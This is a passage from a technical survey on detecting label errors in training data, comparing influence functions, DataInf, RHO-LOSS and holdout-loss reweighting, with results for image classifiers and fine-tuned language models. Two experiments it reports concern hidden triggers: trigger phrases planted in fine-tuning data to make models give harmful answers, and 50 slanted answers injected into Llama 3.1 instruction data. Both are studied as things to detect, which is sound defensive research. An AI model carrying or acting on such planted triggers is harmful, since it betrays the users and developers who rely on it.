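where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label and $x$ contains the word counts. The first factor rises with the loss. The second is larger for emails with unusual combinations of words, which few other emails hold in place. An email with $p=0.2$ and a second factor of 3 scores 1.92, while one with $p=0.1$ and a second factor of 2 scores 1.62, although its loss is higher. The second factor also raises the scores of unusual emails with correct labels, so its benefit in this dataset need not carry over to others.

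Self-influence can also find errors that nobody injected. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST digits by self-influence, inspected the top 20, and judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. This check counts ambiguous digits as successes, and it does not show whether ranking by loss would have found the same images.

### DataInf and models with low-rank adapters

The Hessian of a model with a million trainable parameters has a trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an approximation for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which have far fewer trainable parameters.

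They start from a common simplification. Within each layer, the average product of each training gradient $g_i$ with itself replaces the Hessian, and a small number $\lambda$ added along the diagonal makes the matrix invertible. DataInf then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

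Each inverse on the right has a simple formula:

$$\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

Only dot products between gradients remain, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The two sides of the approximation can differ a lot. With one parameter, squared gradients of 1 and 9, and $\lambda=0.5$, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.39. Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows no faster than the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend DataInf for small adapters. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores when the adapter had rank 1. The correlation was 0.50 for the Hessian-free score, which is the plain dot product of the two gradients, and 0.45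 for LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse step by step.

Kwon and colleagues tested detection on RoBERTa-large, a text model with 355 million parameters, using four two-class tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests: recognising paraphrases (MRPC), film-review sentiment (SST-2), matching questions (QQP) and inference about pronouns (WNLI). They flipped 20% of the training labels at random, fine-tuned rank-4 adapters and scored each training example by its influence on validation loss. Over 20 runs, DataInf detected the flipped labels significantly better than the Hessian-free score and LiSSA on all four tasks, and about as well as exact influence. They plot the AUCs but don't give the numbers. Scoring 4,500 QQP examples took 13 seconds with DataInf and more than three hours with the exact formula.

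DataInf sometimes found mislabelled examples better than the exact influence calculation did, so a more accurate estimate of influence is not necessarily a better suspicion score. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because exact influence is not designed to find wrong labels, and a correctly labelled but ambiguous example near the boundary between two classes can also have a large influence. They add that the choice of $\lambda$ may have hurt the exact scores, and leave this question to later work.

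The test compares influence methods only with one another and leaves out the loss and the logit margin, which take less compute and often detect random flips well. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) uses the same 20% flips on five GLUE tasks to compare ways of computing influence. Such a comparison can show which influence method is best, but not whether a user should prefer influence to loss.

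### Tracing the outputs of larger models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, language models with about 7 billion parameters each, using low-rank adapters. They then tested whether each method could find training examples of the same kind as a given test example.

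The first experiment mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, and the methods had to trace a harmful answer back to the harmful examples. The second used sentences with five emotions, ten kinds of sentence transformation and ten kinds of arithmetic problem. In the third, some training examples contained one of several trigger phrases that led the model to give harmful answers, and the methods had to find the examples with the same phrase.

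Li and colleagues compared the influence methods with RepSim, which measures the similarity between the model's internal representations of two texts. The table gives results for Llama 2 as percentages. "Top example" is how often the highest-ranked training example was of the right kind. For a category with $c$ training examples, "coverage" is the share of those examples that ranked in the top $c$.

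| Task | DataInf, top example | DataInf, coverage | RepSim, top example | RepSim, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of data | 92.5 | 58.8 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Harmful examples, 25% of data | 52.5 | 24.0 | 97.5 | 49.7 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of data | 7.3 | 13.6 | 97.7 | 51.3 |
| Emotions | 33.2 | 27.5 | 88.5 | 48.0 |
| Sentence transformations | 39.0 | 24.4 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Arithmetic problems | 99.0 | 85.2 | 100 | 100 |
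| One trigger phrase | 73.0 | 76.0 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Three trigger phrases | 52.0 | 35.4 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Five trigger phrases | 26.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 91.3 |

Random ranking would give a coverage of about 50%, 25% and 8% in the first three rows, so DataInf was at chance in the second row and only slightly above it in the third. RepSim did much better, but its coverage could be low even when its top example was usually right. On Mistral, with 8% harmful examples, the top example was right 96% of the time but coverage was only 16.1%.

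A training example of the same kind as the test example is not necessarily influential, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method ranked highest. On emotions and sentence transformations, RepSim's selections produced better models than the influence methods' selections did. On arithmetic, models trained on any of the selections did about as well as models trained on the full training set.

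### Three proposed causes

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results first to approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, so the loss curves in relatively few directions. Once $\lambda$ is added, the inverse is then close to $I/\lambda$, and influence reduces to the dot product of two gradients. But $I/\lambda$ is accurate only in the flat directions. If the curvature in some direction is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the true inverse multiplies that component of the gradient by 0.91, while $I/\lambda$ multiplies it by 10. The matrix that DataInf approximates is built from the training gradients, so those gradients lie in the directions where that matrix has curvature.

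The Hessian-free score and LiSSA gave almost identical results. But Kwon and colleagues had already found that LiSSA was unstable on large models and reduced to the Hessian-free score, so the match is weak evidence of how a well-computed inverse Hessian would perform. DataInf's results did differ. On sentence transformations with Llama 2, its top example was right 39% of the time, compared with 14% for the Hessian-free score.

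The second proposed cause is unclear convergence. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but fine-tuning usually stops earlier, and a network can have many minima. When Li and colleagues scored examples at successive points in training, the influence methods' accuracy was low and erratic, while RepSim's stayed high. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, notes that influence functions in such models approximate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining without an example. This response is roughly the effect of changing the example's weight while keeping the model close to its current parameters and predictions. The study also warns that influence can miss redundancy, where removing examples has a measurable effect only if the whole group is removed.

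The third is that parameter change may not track behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters a distance of 0.13, and the share of harmful requests it answered changed by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters the same distance, but the share changed by 90.71 points. This is stronger evidence against judging examples by how far they move the parameters than against the full influence formula, because influence on a test loss also depends on the direction of the change, through the gradient $\nabla\ell(v)$.

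### How far the two papers conflict

The two papers mostly test different things. Kwon and colleagues looked for mislabelled examples by their average effect on a validation set. Li and colleagues started from one known output and looked for training examples like it, which suits a similarity measure such as RepSim. RepSim's success there does not show that it would find flipped labels, because a mislabelled film review can resemble correctly labelled reviews in everything but its label.

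The two studies conflict on the sentence transformations, which Li and colleagues took from *DataInf*. Kwon and colleagues found that 99.7% of the top-ranked examples came from the right category with Llama 2 13B, while Li and colleagues found 24.4% with the 7B model. Differences in model size, training settings and ranking rule may explain some of this gap. Kwon and colleagues ranked examples from most to least helpful, whereas Li and colleagues describe examples with larger absolute scores as more influential. If Li and colleagues ranked by absolute score, harmful examples from other categories would have lowered their result.

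The arithmetic results also differ between the two papers. Li and colleagues suggest that DataInf's earlier success on arithmetic came from matching gradients and not from the inverse Hessian. But in the original test with reasoning steps, the Hessian-free score, which only matches gradients, found 25.8%, while DataInf found 99.6%. In the later test, both found about 85%. Neither paper explains why the Hessian-free score improved so much.

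A more relevant test for finding wrong labels is to inject errors into the data of a newer language model. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) did this with GLUE tasks and found that influence methods worked on RoBERTa and Mistral but detected errors poorly on Llama 3.2 1B compared with a random baseline. DataInf's result on RoBERTa therefore does not carry over to every language model. Model type alone does not explain the failure, since Mistral and Llama both generate text.

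### Errors concentrated in one class

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested label errors in only one direction. They kept the digits 4 and 9 from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, which made about 10% of all the labels wrong. They then trained a small network and averaged each training image's influence over the test images the network misclassified.

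At one threshold, this score caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and flagged 0.4% of the correct ones, which implies a precision of about 96%. For one misclassified test image of a nine, the ten most harmful training images were all nines with flipped labels, and the ten most helpful were correctly labelled nines. The test images could be used to find the errors, even though the errors followed a pattern, because the test labels did not have the same pattern of errors.

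The result was much weaker on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. They consider this better than chance because 20% of the labels were flipped, but that 20% is a share of the positive scans only. If the two classes were equally large, about one in six scans labelled negative would really be positive. Ten scans drawn at random from that group would include at least three flipped ones more than a fifth of the time.

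Average influence over all misclassified scans is better evidence. It tended to be higher for flipped labels, though the scores for flipped and correct labels overlapped considerably. X-rays are harder to classify than digits, but the calculation was also cruder, because Jørgensen and colleagues computed the Hessian for only the last layer of their 11-million-parameter network. They did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear why the result was weaker.

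### Variation between training runs

Influence scores also depend on chance. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. An image had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. A user who deletes suspect examples after one run might delete different ones after another run.

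Averaging over runs does not fully solve this. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. Both deletions raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average, but someone who retrains once will usually benefit only from the first.

f-INE treats the problem as a statistical test. After each epoch, it measures how similar the gradient on a test example is to the gradients on a random batch that includes the suspect example, and to those on a batch that excludes it. Over 100 epochs this gives two sets of 100 values. A threshold that tries to separate the sets misclassifies a share $\alpha$ of the first and a share $\beta$ of the second, and the influence score is

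$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, $\mu$ is 0 and the example makes no detectable difference. If both are 16%, $\mu$ is about 2. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the value of $\mu$ that is furthest from zero. It also trains a second model alongside the first and subtracts that model's similarities, to remove trends that both share.

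f-INE avoids repeated retraining by using the variation between epochs of one run in place of the variation between runs. The model also trains on the suspect example throughout, so f-INE includes no measurements of a model trained without that example.

In a test with 20% of MNIST labels wrong, f-INE's recall was on average 3.8% better than that of ordinary influence functions but almost the same as that of TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training. It also matched TracIn on CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearer on Llama 3.1 8B, which Panda and colleagues fine-tuned on instruction data with 50 added answers slanted against Joe Biden. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these answers, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Relative to their average size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less over three training runs. Data built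 to pass a screen is a harder test than randomly flipped labels, so a method that does well on flipped labels may not detect it.

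## Judging examples against a trusted holdout set or reference model

Measuring how each training example influences the loss on trusted validation examples requires the gradient of every training example. A method that needs less computation is to train a second model, the reference model, on the trusted examples and compare its losses with those of the model being trained. This helps to separate wrong labels from examples that the model has yet to learn, which loss alone cannot do, because a label that the reference model predicts easily is probably right.

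Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a score called RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss) in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*. They wanted to speed up training on large web datasets, where a model doesn't need to train on most examples. At each step, their program draws a batch of, for example, 320 examples, scores them all and trains on the 32 that score highest.

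### Deriving the score

Let $D_t$ be the examples the model has trained on so far, and let $H$ be the holdout set, with inputs $x_H$ and labels $y_H$. The best next example $(x,y)$ is the one that most improves the model's predictions on the holdout set. Training on every candidate to find out would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut:

$$\frac{p(y_H \mid x_H, D_t, (x,y))}{p(y_H \mid x_H, D_t)} = \frac{p(y \mid x, D_t, H)}{p(y \mid x, D_t)}$$

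The left side is the factor by which learning the example raises the probability of the holdout labels. The right side is the factor by which learning the holdout set raises the probability of the example's label. If the holdout set raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.6, learning the example makes the holdout labels six times as probable. (The equation assumes that an input without its label carries no information about other labels.)

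The logarithm of the right side is a difference between two cross-entropy losses. The second of these belongs to a model trained on both $D_t$ and $H$, which would need updating after every step. Mindermann and colleagues instead train the reference model once, on $H$ alone, and store its losses:

$$S = L(y \mid x; D_t) - L(y \mid x; H)$$

An example that the model has already learned has a low current loss, and its score cannot exceed that loss. A mislabelled example has a high current loss, but its loss under the reference model is also high, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is small. The score is high only when the label has a high loss under the current model and a low loss under the reference model.

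A low score is therefore not evidence of a wrong label. A learned example with a current loss of 0.1 and a reference loss of 0.3 scores −0.2, and so does a mislabelled one with losses of 3.0 and 3.2. This doesn't matter for RHO-LOSS, which skips both, but someone looking for errors to correct would do better to rank examples by reference loss alone.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the approximations on QMNIST, an extended version of the MNIST digits, with 10% random errors. They compared them with a nearly exact version that retrained five networks after every step. The rank correlation with the nearly exact version's scores was 0.76 for a single network that took one gradient step at a time. It fell to 0.63 when the reference model also stayed fixed, and to 0.51 when the reference model was smaller as well. Part of the decline is because each version trains on different examples.

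A fixed reference model gives a less exact score than one updated during training, but it can still work better. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random label errors, the fixed model led to 88.6% accuracy and the updated one to 86.1%. The updated model trained on the selected examples, including some with wrong labels, and its accuracy fell as training went on.

### Tests with random and confusable errors

The table shows final test accuracy in percent. CINIC-10 is a larger set of small photographs in ten classes. "Highest loss" selects the examples with the highest current loss, and "lowest reference loss" uses only the second half of the RHO-LOSS score.

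| Dataset | Added errors | Ordinary training | Highest loss | Lowest reference loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 85 | 28 | 62 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 54 | 42 | 43 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 50 | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | None | 80 | 36 | 60 | 83 |
| CINIC-10 | 10% | 78 | 16 | 64 | 82 |

RHO-LOSS needs both parts of its score, the current model's loss and the reference loss. Random label errors lowered its accuracy by at most a point. Selection by highest loss failed with the same errors, picking far more wrong labels than random selection would. Selection by lowest reference loss was hardly affected by the errors but did badly even on clean data, because it repeatedly chose easy examples.

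The comparison with ordinary training is less fair because, on the two CIFAR datasets, the reference model trained on a holdout set as large as the training set, and ordinary training did not get those images. Mindermann and colleagues also tried a version without extra data, in which two reference models each train on half of the training set and score the other half. On clean labels, this version beat ordinary training by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on CINIC-10. It also kept most of the speed gain, reaching 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs, compared with 177 for ordinary training. They report no results for this version with added label errors.

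A trusted holdout set is most valuable when the errors follow a pattern. In another QMNIST test, Mindermann and colleagues took the four classes that a trained model confused most often and changed half of their labels, so that half of the 2s, for example, were labelled "5". The two labels are then equally common for pictures of a 2, so the small-loss rule cannot tell which is wrong. RHO-LOSS still trained well, while selection by high loss or large gradients got worse. The reference model had learned from 50,000 separate digits, which can show which label is correct as long as their own labels do not contain the same errors.

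### How good the reference model must be

The reference model can be much weaker than the model it helps to train. On Clothing1M, Mindermann and colleagues used one with an accuracy of only 62.2%. With it, a larger network needed two epochs to match the best accuracy that ordinary training reached in 50. The larger network's final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for ordinary training. Matching ordinary training took 2.7 times less computation, including the computation used to train the reference model. Computation fell by less than the number of training steps because the method computes the loss on ten examples for each one it trains on.

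A weak reference model can be good enough because only the ranking of examples matters. If all its losses are 0.5 too high, every score falls by 0.5 and the program selects the same examples. Wrong labels that follow no pattern are also still hard for a small model to predict.

The reference model for Clothing1M was trained on a tenth of the same web labels, not on trusted data, and Pickler and colleagues list the dataset's noise rate as 38%. The speedup on Clothing1M shows that RHO-LOSS can be useful without clean labels, but the method may not have avoided the wrong ones, because most of the speedup could have come from skipping examples the model had already learned.

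Weakness does harm when it is uneven. The next table follows two examples, each with a current loss of 3.0.

| Example | Reference model | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but correct | Good | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hard but correct | Weak on this kind of example | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Mislabelled | Good | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Mislabelled | Has learned the same error | 0.4 | 2.6 |

If the reference model is weak on hard examples, the correctly labelled hard example scores 0.1, close to the −0.2 of a mislabelled one, so training skips it. A reference model that has learned the same error as the training data is worse. The mislabelled example then scores 2.6, higher than the hard correct example does under a good reference model, so training gives it priority, and choosing examples at random would be safer.

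A reference model tends to be weaker on rare classes, because a holdout set drawn from the same source as the training data contains few examples of them. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 classes supplied 80% of the data, and RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer examples from the other 80 classes than random selection did. They count this as an advantage, since the rare classes matter less for average accuracy on test data with the same imbalance. Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023) treat it as a defect. Their method, *REDUCR*, trains a separate reference model for each class, giving extra weight to that class, and raises the priority of whichever classes the main model is doing worst on during training. They report that it improved accuracy on the worst class of Clothing1M by around 15% over the best earlier selection methods.

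### Holdout examples in the prompt

A language model can adapt to examples placed in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is known as in-context learning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this to do without a reference model in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*. They compute the loss of the same model twice, once normally and once with holdout examples in the prompt:

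$$S = \ell(y \mid x; \theta_t) - \ell(y \mid x, H; \theta_t)$$

A training example scores high if a few good answers in the prompt make its own answer much easier to predict, because this means the answers have something in common. The whole holdout set would not fit in a prompt, so the method uses the three holdout examples most similar to the training example. Using one, five or ten gave slightly worse results in the one setting tested.

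By default, the method computes all scores once, before training begins, so an example's score cannot fall when the model learns it. This version therefore lacks one of the two advantages of RHO-LOSS. Recomputing the scores five times during training helped only slightly, winning 52.8% of comparisons with the default. Scoring once added about 1.5% to the training time, compared with roughly 10% for RHO-LOSS and its reference model.

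The experiments covered four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some experiments trained the models on written answers, and others trained them on pairs of answers using the preference methods DPO and SimPO. GPT-4o then chose between the outputs of two trained models. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that the in-context method won, as a range across the four models.

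| Trained on | Dataset | Against no reweighting | Against RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Alpaca | 71–83 | 49–51 |
| Answers | Yahoo Answers | 79–85 | 47–54 |
| Pairs (DPO) | UltraFeedback | 61–65 | 47–52 |
| Pairs (DPO) | SHP-2 | 70–80 | 48–57 |
| Pairs (SimPO) | UltraFeedback | 62–66 | 47–51 |
| Pairs (SimPO) | SHP-2 | 63–94 | 46–51 |

Over all 24 comparisons with RHO-LOSS, the average was 49.6%. The in-context version is cheaper than RHO-LOSS, and on this measure about equally good.

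Each figure comes from a single training run, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues repeated the Yahoo experiment with three random seeds for the two 8-billion-parameter models. The win rates over ordinary training remained high, at about 82%. Llama 8B's smaller lead over RHO-LOSS disappeared, with its win rate falling from 54.0% in the main experiment to an average of 49.9% over the three seeds.

The high win rates also measure similarity to the dataset's answers rather than quality. GPT-4o's instructions were to choose the answer closer to the dataset's in content, length and style, "not necessarily the higher quality". In the Yahoo experiment, the holdout and test examples were about sport and most of the training data covered other topics, so the task was to find relevant examples, not errors. Answers about sport are also shorter, averaging 62 tokens against 86 for other topics. Asked whether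 there are sports in which it helps to be small, the ordinary model suggested wrestling in a full sentence and the reweighted model replied "Polo." The dataset's answer is "A Jockey." The reweighted model's reply is closer to this in style but not clearly more correct.

One of the paper's examples shows that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. Two answers describe the types of facial recognition used in security systems. The first lists four actual types and scores 5.56. The second includes fingerprints and iris scans, which are not facial recognition, and scores 15.40.

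Much of the gain comes from the holdout set itself. A Llama 8B model trained only on the 3,000 holdout examples from Yahoo won about 42% of comparisons with the reweighted model, while a model trained on all the data without reweighting won about 15%. With a few thousand trusted examples, it is therefore worth trying to train on those alone before building a scoring system around them.

### Corrupted mathematics solutions

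A test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is better evidence about errors because it measures how many final answers are correct and needs no judge. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set aside 1,000 good solutions as the holdout set and corrupted 40% of the remaining training solutions by removing the reasoning steps, shuffling them, or having a weaker model rewrite them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

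| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Original solutions | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Corrupted solutions, no reweighting | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| Corrupted, RHO-LOSS weights | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Corrupted, in-context weights | 80.0 | 83.0 |

Reweighting recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. But the relevant comparison for a user is with no fine-tuning, since nobody would use a model whose accuracy had dropped from 75% to 53%. In-context weights gained 4.7 points over that baseline for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so chance alone moves each score by about a point, and the difference between the two kinds of weights on Llama means little. The table omits training on the 1,000 good solutions alone, an approach that did well in the Yahoo experiment.

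These corruptions also differ from wrong labels. A solution without its reasoning steps can still end in the right answer, and it looks so unlike the holdout solutions that comparing the two should easily reveal it. A solution in the usual format with one arithmetic mistake would be a harder test.

### Turning scores into weights

RHO-LOSS uses its scores to select examples. To reweight them instead, one needs a formula that turns scores into weights. Two common choices for a batch with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the softmax function with temperature $T$ and max-min scaling:

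$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

For a batch of three examples, they give these weights:

| Score | Softmax, $T=1$ | Softmax, $T=0.1$ | Max-min scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | nearly 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.12 | nearly 0 | 0 |

The temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the top-scoring example. It doesn't change the order of the examples here, because it is applied after the scores are computed. At a temperature of 10, the weights would be 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31, so reweighting would have almost no effect. At 0.1, the model would train almost entirely on one of the three examples, so a mislabelled example with a high score could supply nearly the whole gradient.

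The right temperature depends on the size of the scores. Summing the token losses of a 100-token answer, instead of averaging them, makes the score 100 times as large, which has the same effect on softmax weights as dividing the temperature by 100. At a temperature of 1, the weights of the two facial recognition answers, with scores of 5.56 and 15.40, would differ by a factor of almost 19,000.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose max-min scaling to avoid this exponential amplification. It has no temperature to set, and multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the weights unchanged. Their ablation experiments, which vary one design choice at a time, do not compare max-min scaling with softmax weights.

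Max-min scaling gives the lowest-scoring example in every batch a weight of 0, even if all the labels are correct. With batches of 16, this excludes about 6% of a clean dataset each epoch, and examples scoring just above the minimum also have little influence. If a batch contains several errors, only the lowest-scoring example is sure to be excluded.

The weights also depend on which examples share a batch, and one extreme score can push the other weights close to 1 or close to 0. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 become weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. If a fourth example with a score of −9 joins them, the same three have weights of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. If the fourth score is 10 instead, their weights fall to 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and the fourth example has a weight of 1. The total weight is 2.97 when the fourth score is −9 and 1.03 when it is 10. The published formula does not divide by this total, so some batches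 produce much larger gradients than others.

### Filtering or reweighting

Filtering uses the same scores but gives every example a weight of 0 or 1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared filtering with reweighting on Yahoo Answers, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept only the examples that scored above a chosen percentile and measured how often the resulting model beat the reweighted one.

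| Examples kept | Share of data | Wins against reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 50th percentile | 50% | 40.8% |
| Above the 75th percentile | 25% | 48.7% |
| Above the 90th percentile | 10% | 40.1% |

The best filter scored 1.3 points below reweighting. With 3,000 test questions, a gap that small could easily be chance, even before accounting for variation between training runs. The main advantage of reweighting in this test is that the user does not have to find the right percentile, since setting it too high or too low lowered the score by about eight points. The strictest filter also left the least data, so it may have done worse partly because the model trained for fewer steps.

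On the corrupted GSM8K data, neither keeping the top half of each batch nor reweighting was clearly better. For Llama, keeping the top half gave 80.2% accuracy, slightly above the 80.0% from reweighting. For Qwen, it gave 80.5%, well below the 83.0% from reweighting and no better than the model without fine-tuning.

### Small holdout sets

In *Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) varied the number of trusted examples. Their method, DVC, selects 20% of a pool of labelled texts to train a small new classifier. It gives priority to texts whose gradients agree with the average gradient on the trusted examples and whose labels match those of the most similar trusted texts.

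The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, on two tasks, classifying questions by type (Trec) and film reviews by sentiment. In the noisy versions, the pool combines four sources in which 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels are wrong.

| Task | Pool | 128 trusted examples | 512 trusted examples | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trec | Clean | 62.4 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
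| Trec | Noisy | 56.5 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Film reviews | Clean | 66.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Film reviews | Noisy | 62.1 | 66.2 | 62.9 |

With 128 trusted examples, DVC did worse than random selection in all four cases, even after Zhang, Wang and colleagues retuned its settings for the smaller set. With 512, it beat random selection only on the noisy pools, and its 0.8-point lead on Trec was far smaller than the variation between runs. A clean pool has no errors to remove, so any bias in the selection does harm with no offsetting benefit.

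Rare classes explain part of the damage. Trec has a small class of questions about abbreviations, and the three sets of 128 trusted examples each contained only one to three of them. With the noisy pool, the F1 score for this class was 10.9 with 128 trusted examples and 43.2 with 512. Because Trec has six classes, this class accounts for about 5 of the 14.5 points gained with the larger set.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues included RHO-LOSS in their main comparison, with 512 trusted examples for four of the tasks and 256 for four others, but did not vary the holdout size. RHO-LOSS averaged 73.4, against 71.1 for random selection. On AG-News it scored only 76.6, against 86.4 for random selection, probably because the reference data was weak relative to the pool. A classifier trained only on the trusted AG-News examples scored 66.9, almost 20 points below one trained on a random selection. On the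 other seven tasks, the gap was at most 6 points. The Clothing1M reference model had 62% accuracy but was only about 8 points behind ordinary training, so low accuracy alone may matter less than the size of the gap between the reference model and a model trained on the pool.

These classifiers have fewer than 40,000 parameters and learn from word counts. A pretrained language model could probably learn more from 128 examples, but rare classes would still be a problem.

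### Noisy holdout sets

Random errors in the holdout labels narrow the score gap between correct and wrong labels but do not reverse it. In a two-class task with 10% of the holdout labels wrong, an ideal reference model that reproduces the label frequencies in its training data has a loss of 0.11 on a correct label and 2.30 on a wrong one. If 40% are wrong, the losses are 0.51 and 0.92. Correct labels still have the lower loss, but the difference has shrunk from 2.2 to 0.4, and ordinary variation between examples can easily hide it.

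Label errors that mostly run in one direction are more dangerous. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) tests a related use of holdout data, choosing the best of several trained models. On a synthetic two-class problem, Nikolaou flipped 0 labels to 1 with a given probability, and never the reverse. Choosing the model with the fewest errors on the noisy holdout labels worked well up to a flip rate of 30%. At 40%, the chosen model's error rate was 5.1 percentage points above the best available model's.

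The reason lies in the ambiguous inputs. Take an input that truly belongs to class 1 with a probability of 20%, so that the best prediction is 0. With a flip rate of 30%, it carries the label 1 with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, and 0 is still the more common label. With a flip rate of 40%, the figure is 52%. A model that predicts 1 now makes fewer errors on the holdout labels, although it makes more errors in reality. In general, if a share $\rho_0$ of the zeros and a share $\rho_1$ of the ones have flipped labels, the noisy majority is 1 whenever the true probability of class 1 exceeds

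$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

This threshold is 0.5 when the two shares are equal. If only zeros flip, it is 0.29 when 30% of them do and 0.17 when 40% do. More holdout data would not help, because the noisy labels consistently favour the wrong model.

The experiment was about choosing between models, not scoring training examples, and it did not involve language models. But the same arithmetic applies to a reference model. If trained on these labels, it would learn to predict the flipped label for ambiguous inputs and would give that label the lower loss, like the reference model that had learned the same error as the training data.

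Random errors in a holdout set do not change which model is best on average, but they make small holdout sets less reliable. Nikolaou compared holdout sets of 113 to 359 examples with sets of 40 on five real datasets with 20% or 30% random errors. The chosen model's error rate was 0.3 points above the best model's with the larger sets and 0.9 points above it with the smaller ones.

One-way errors can be corrected for if their rates are known. When Nikolaou adjusted the holdout loss using the true noise transition matrix, the chosen model stayed within 0.8 points of the best even at a flip rate of 40%. A user would have to estimate that matrix, which Nikolaou did on 15 real datasets by comparing the given labels with the majority vote of 19 models. Combined with five-fold cross-validation, the correction reduced the average excess error from 2.0 to 1.5 points, and nearly all of the gain came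 from datasets with class-dependent errors. The estimate can fail when most of the models have learned the same errors.

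## Reversed preferences in preference training

Preference data record which of two answers a person or a model judged better. Each pair has only one possible wrong label, the reverse of the right one, so symmetric and paired noise are the same. Errors can still be more common in some kinds of pair than in others.

### What a reversed pair does

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on such pairs without first building a separate model to score answers. (It is one of the two preference methods to which Zhang, Yang and colleagues applied their in-context weights.) DPO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

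$$r(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad m = \beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]$$

The quantity $r(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely. The margin $m$ is positive if training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets its scale. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ serves as the probability that the chosen answer is better. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a strength proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$.

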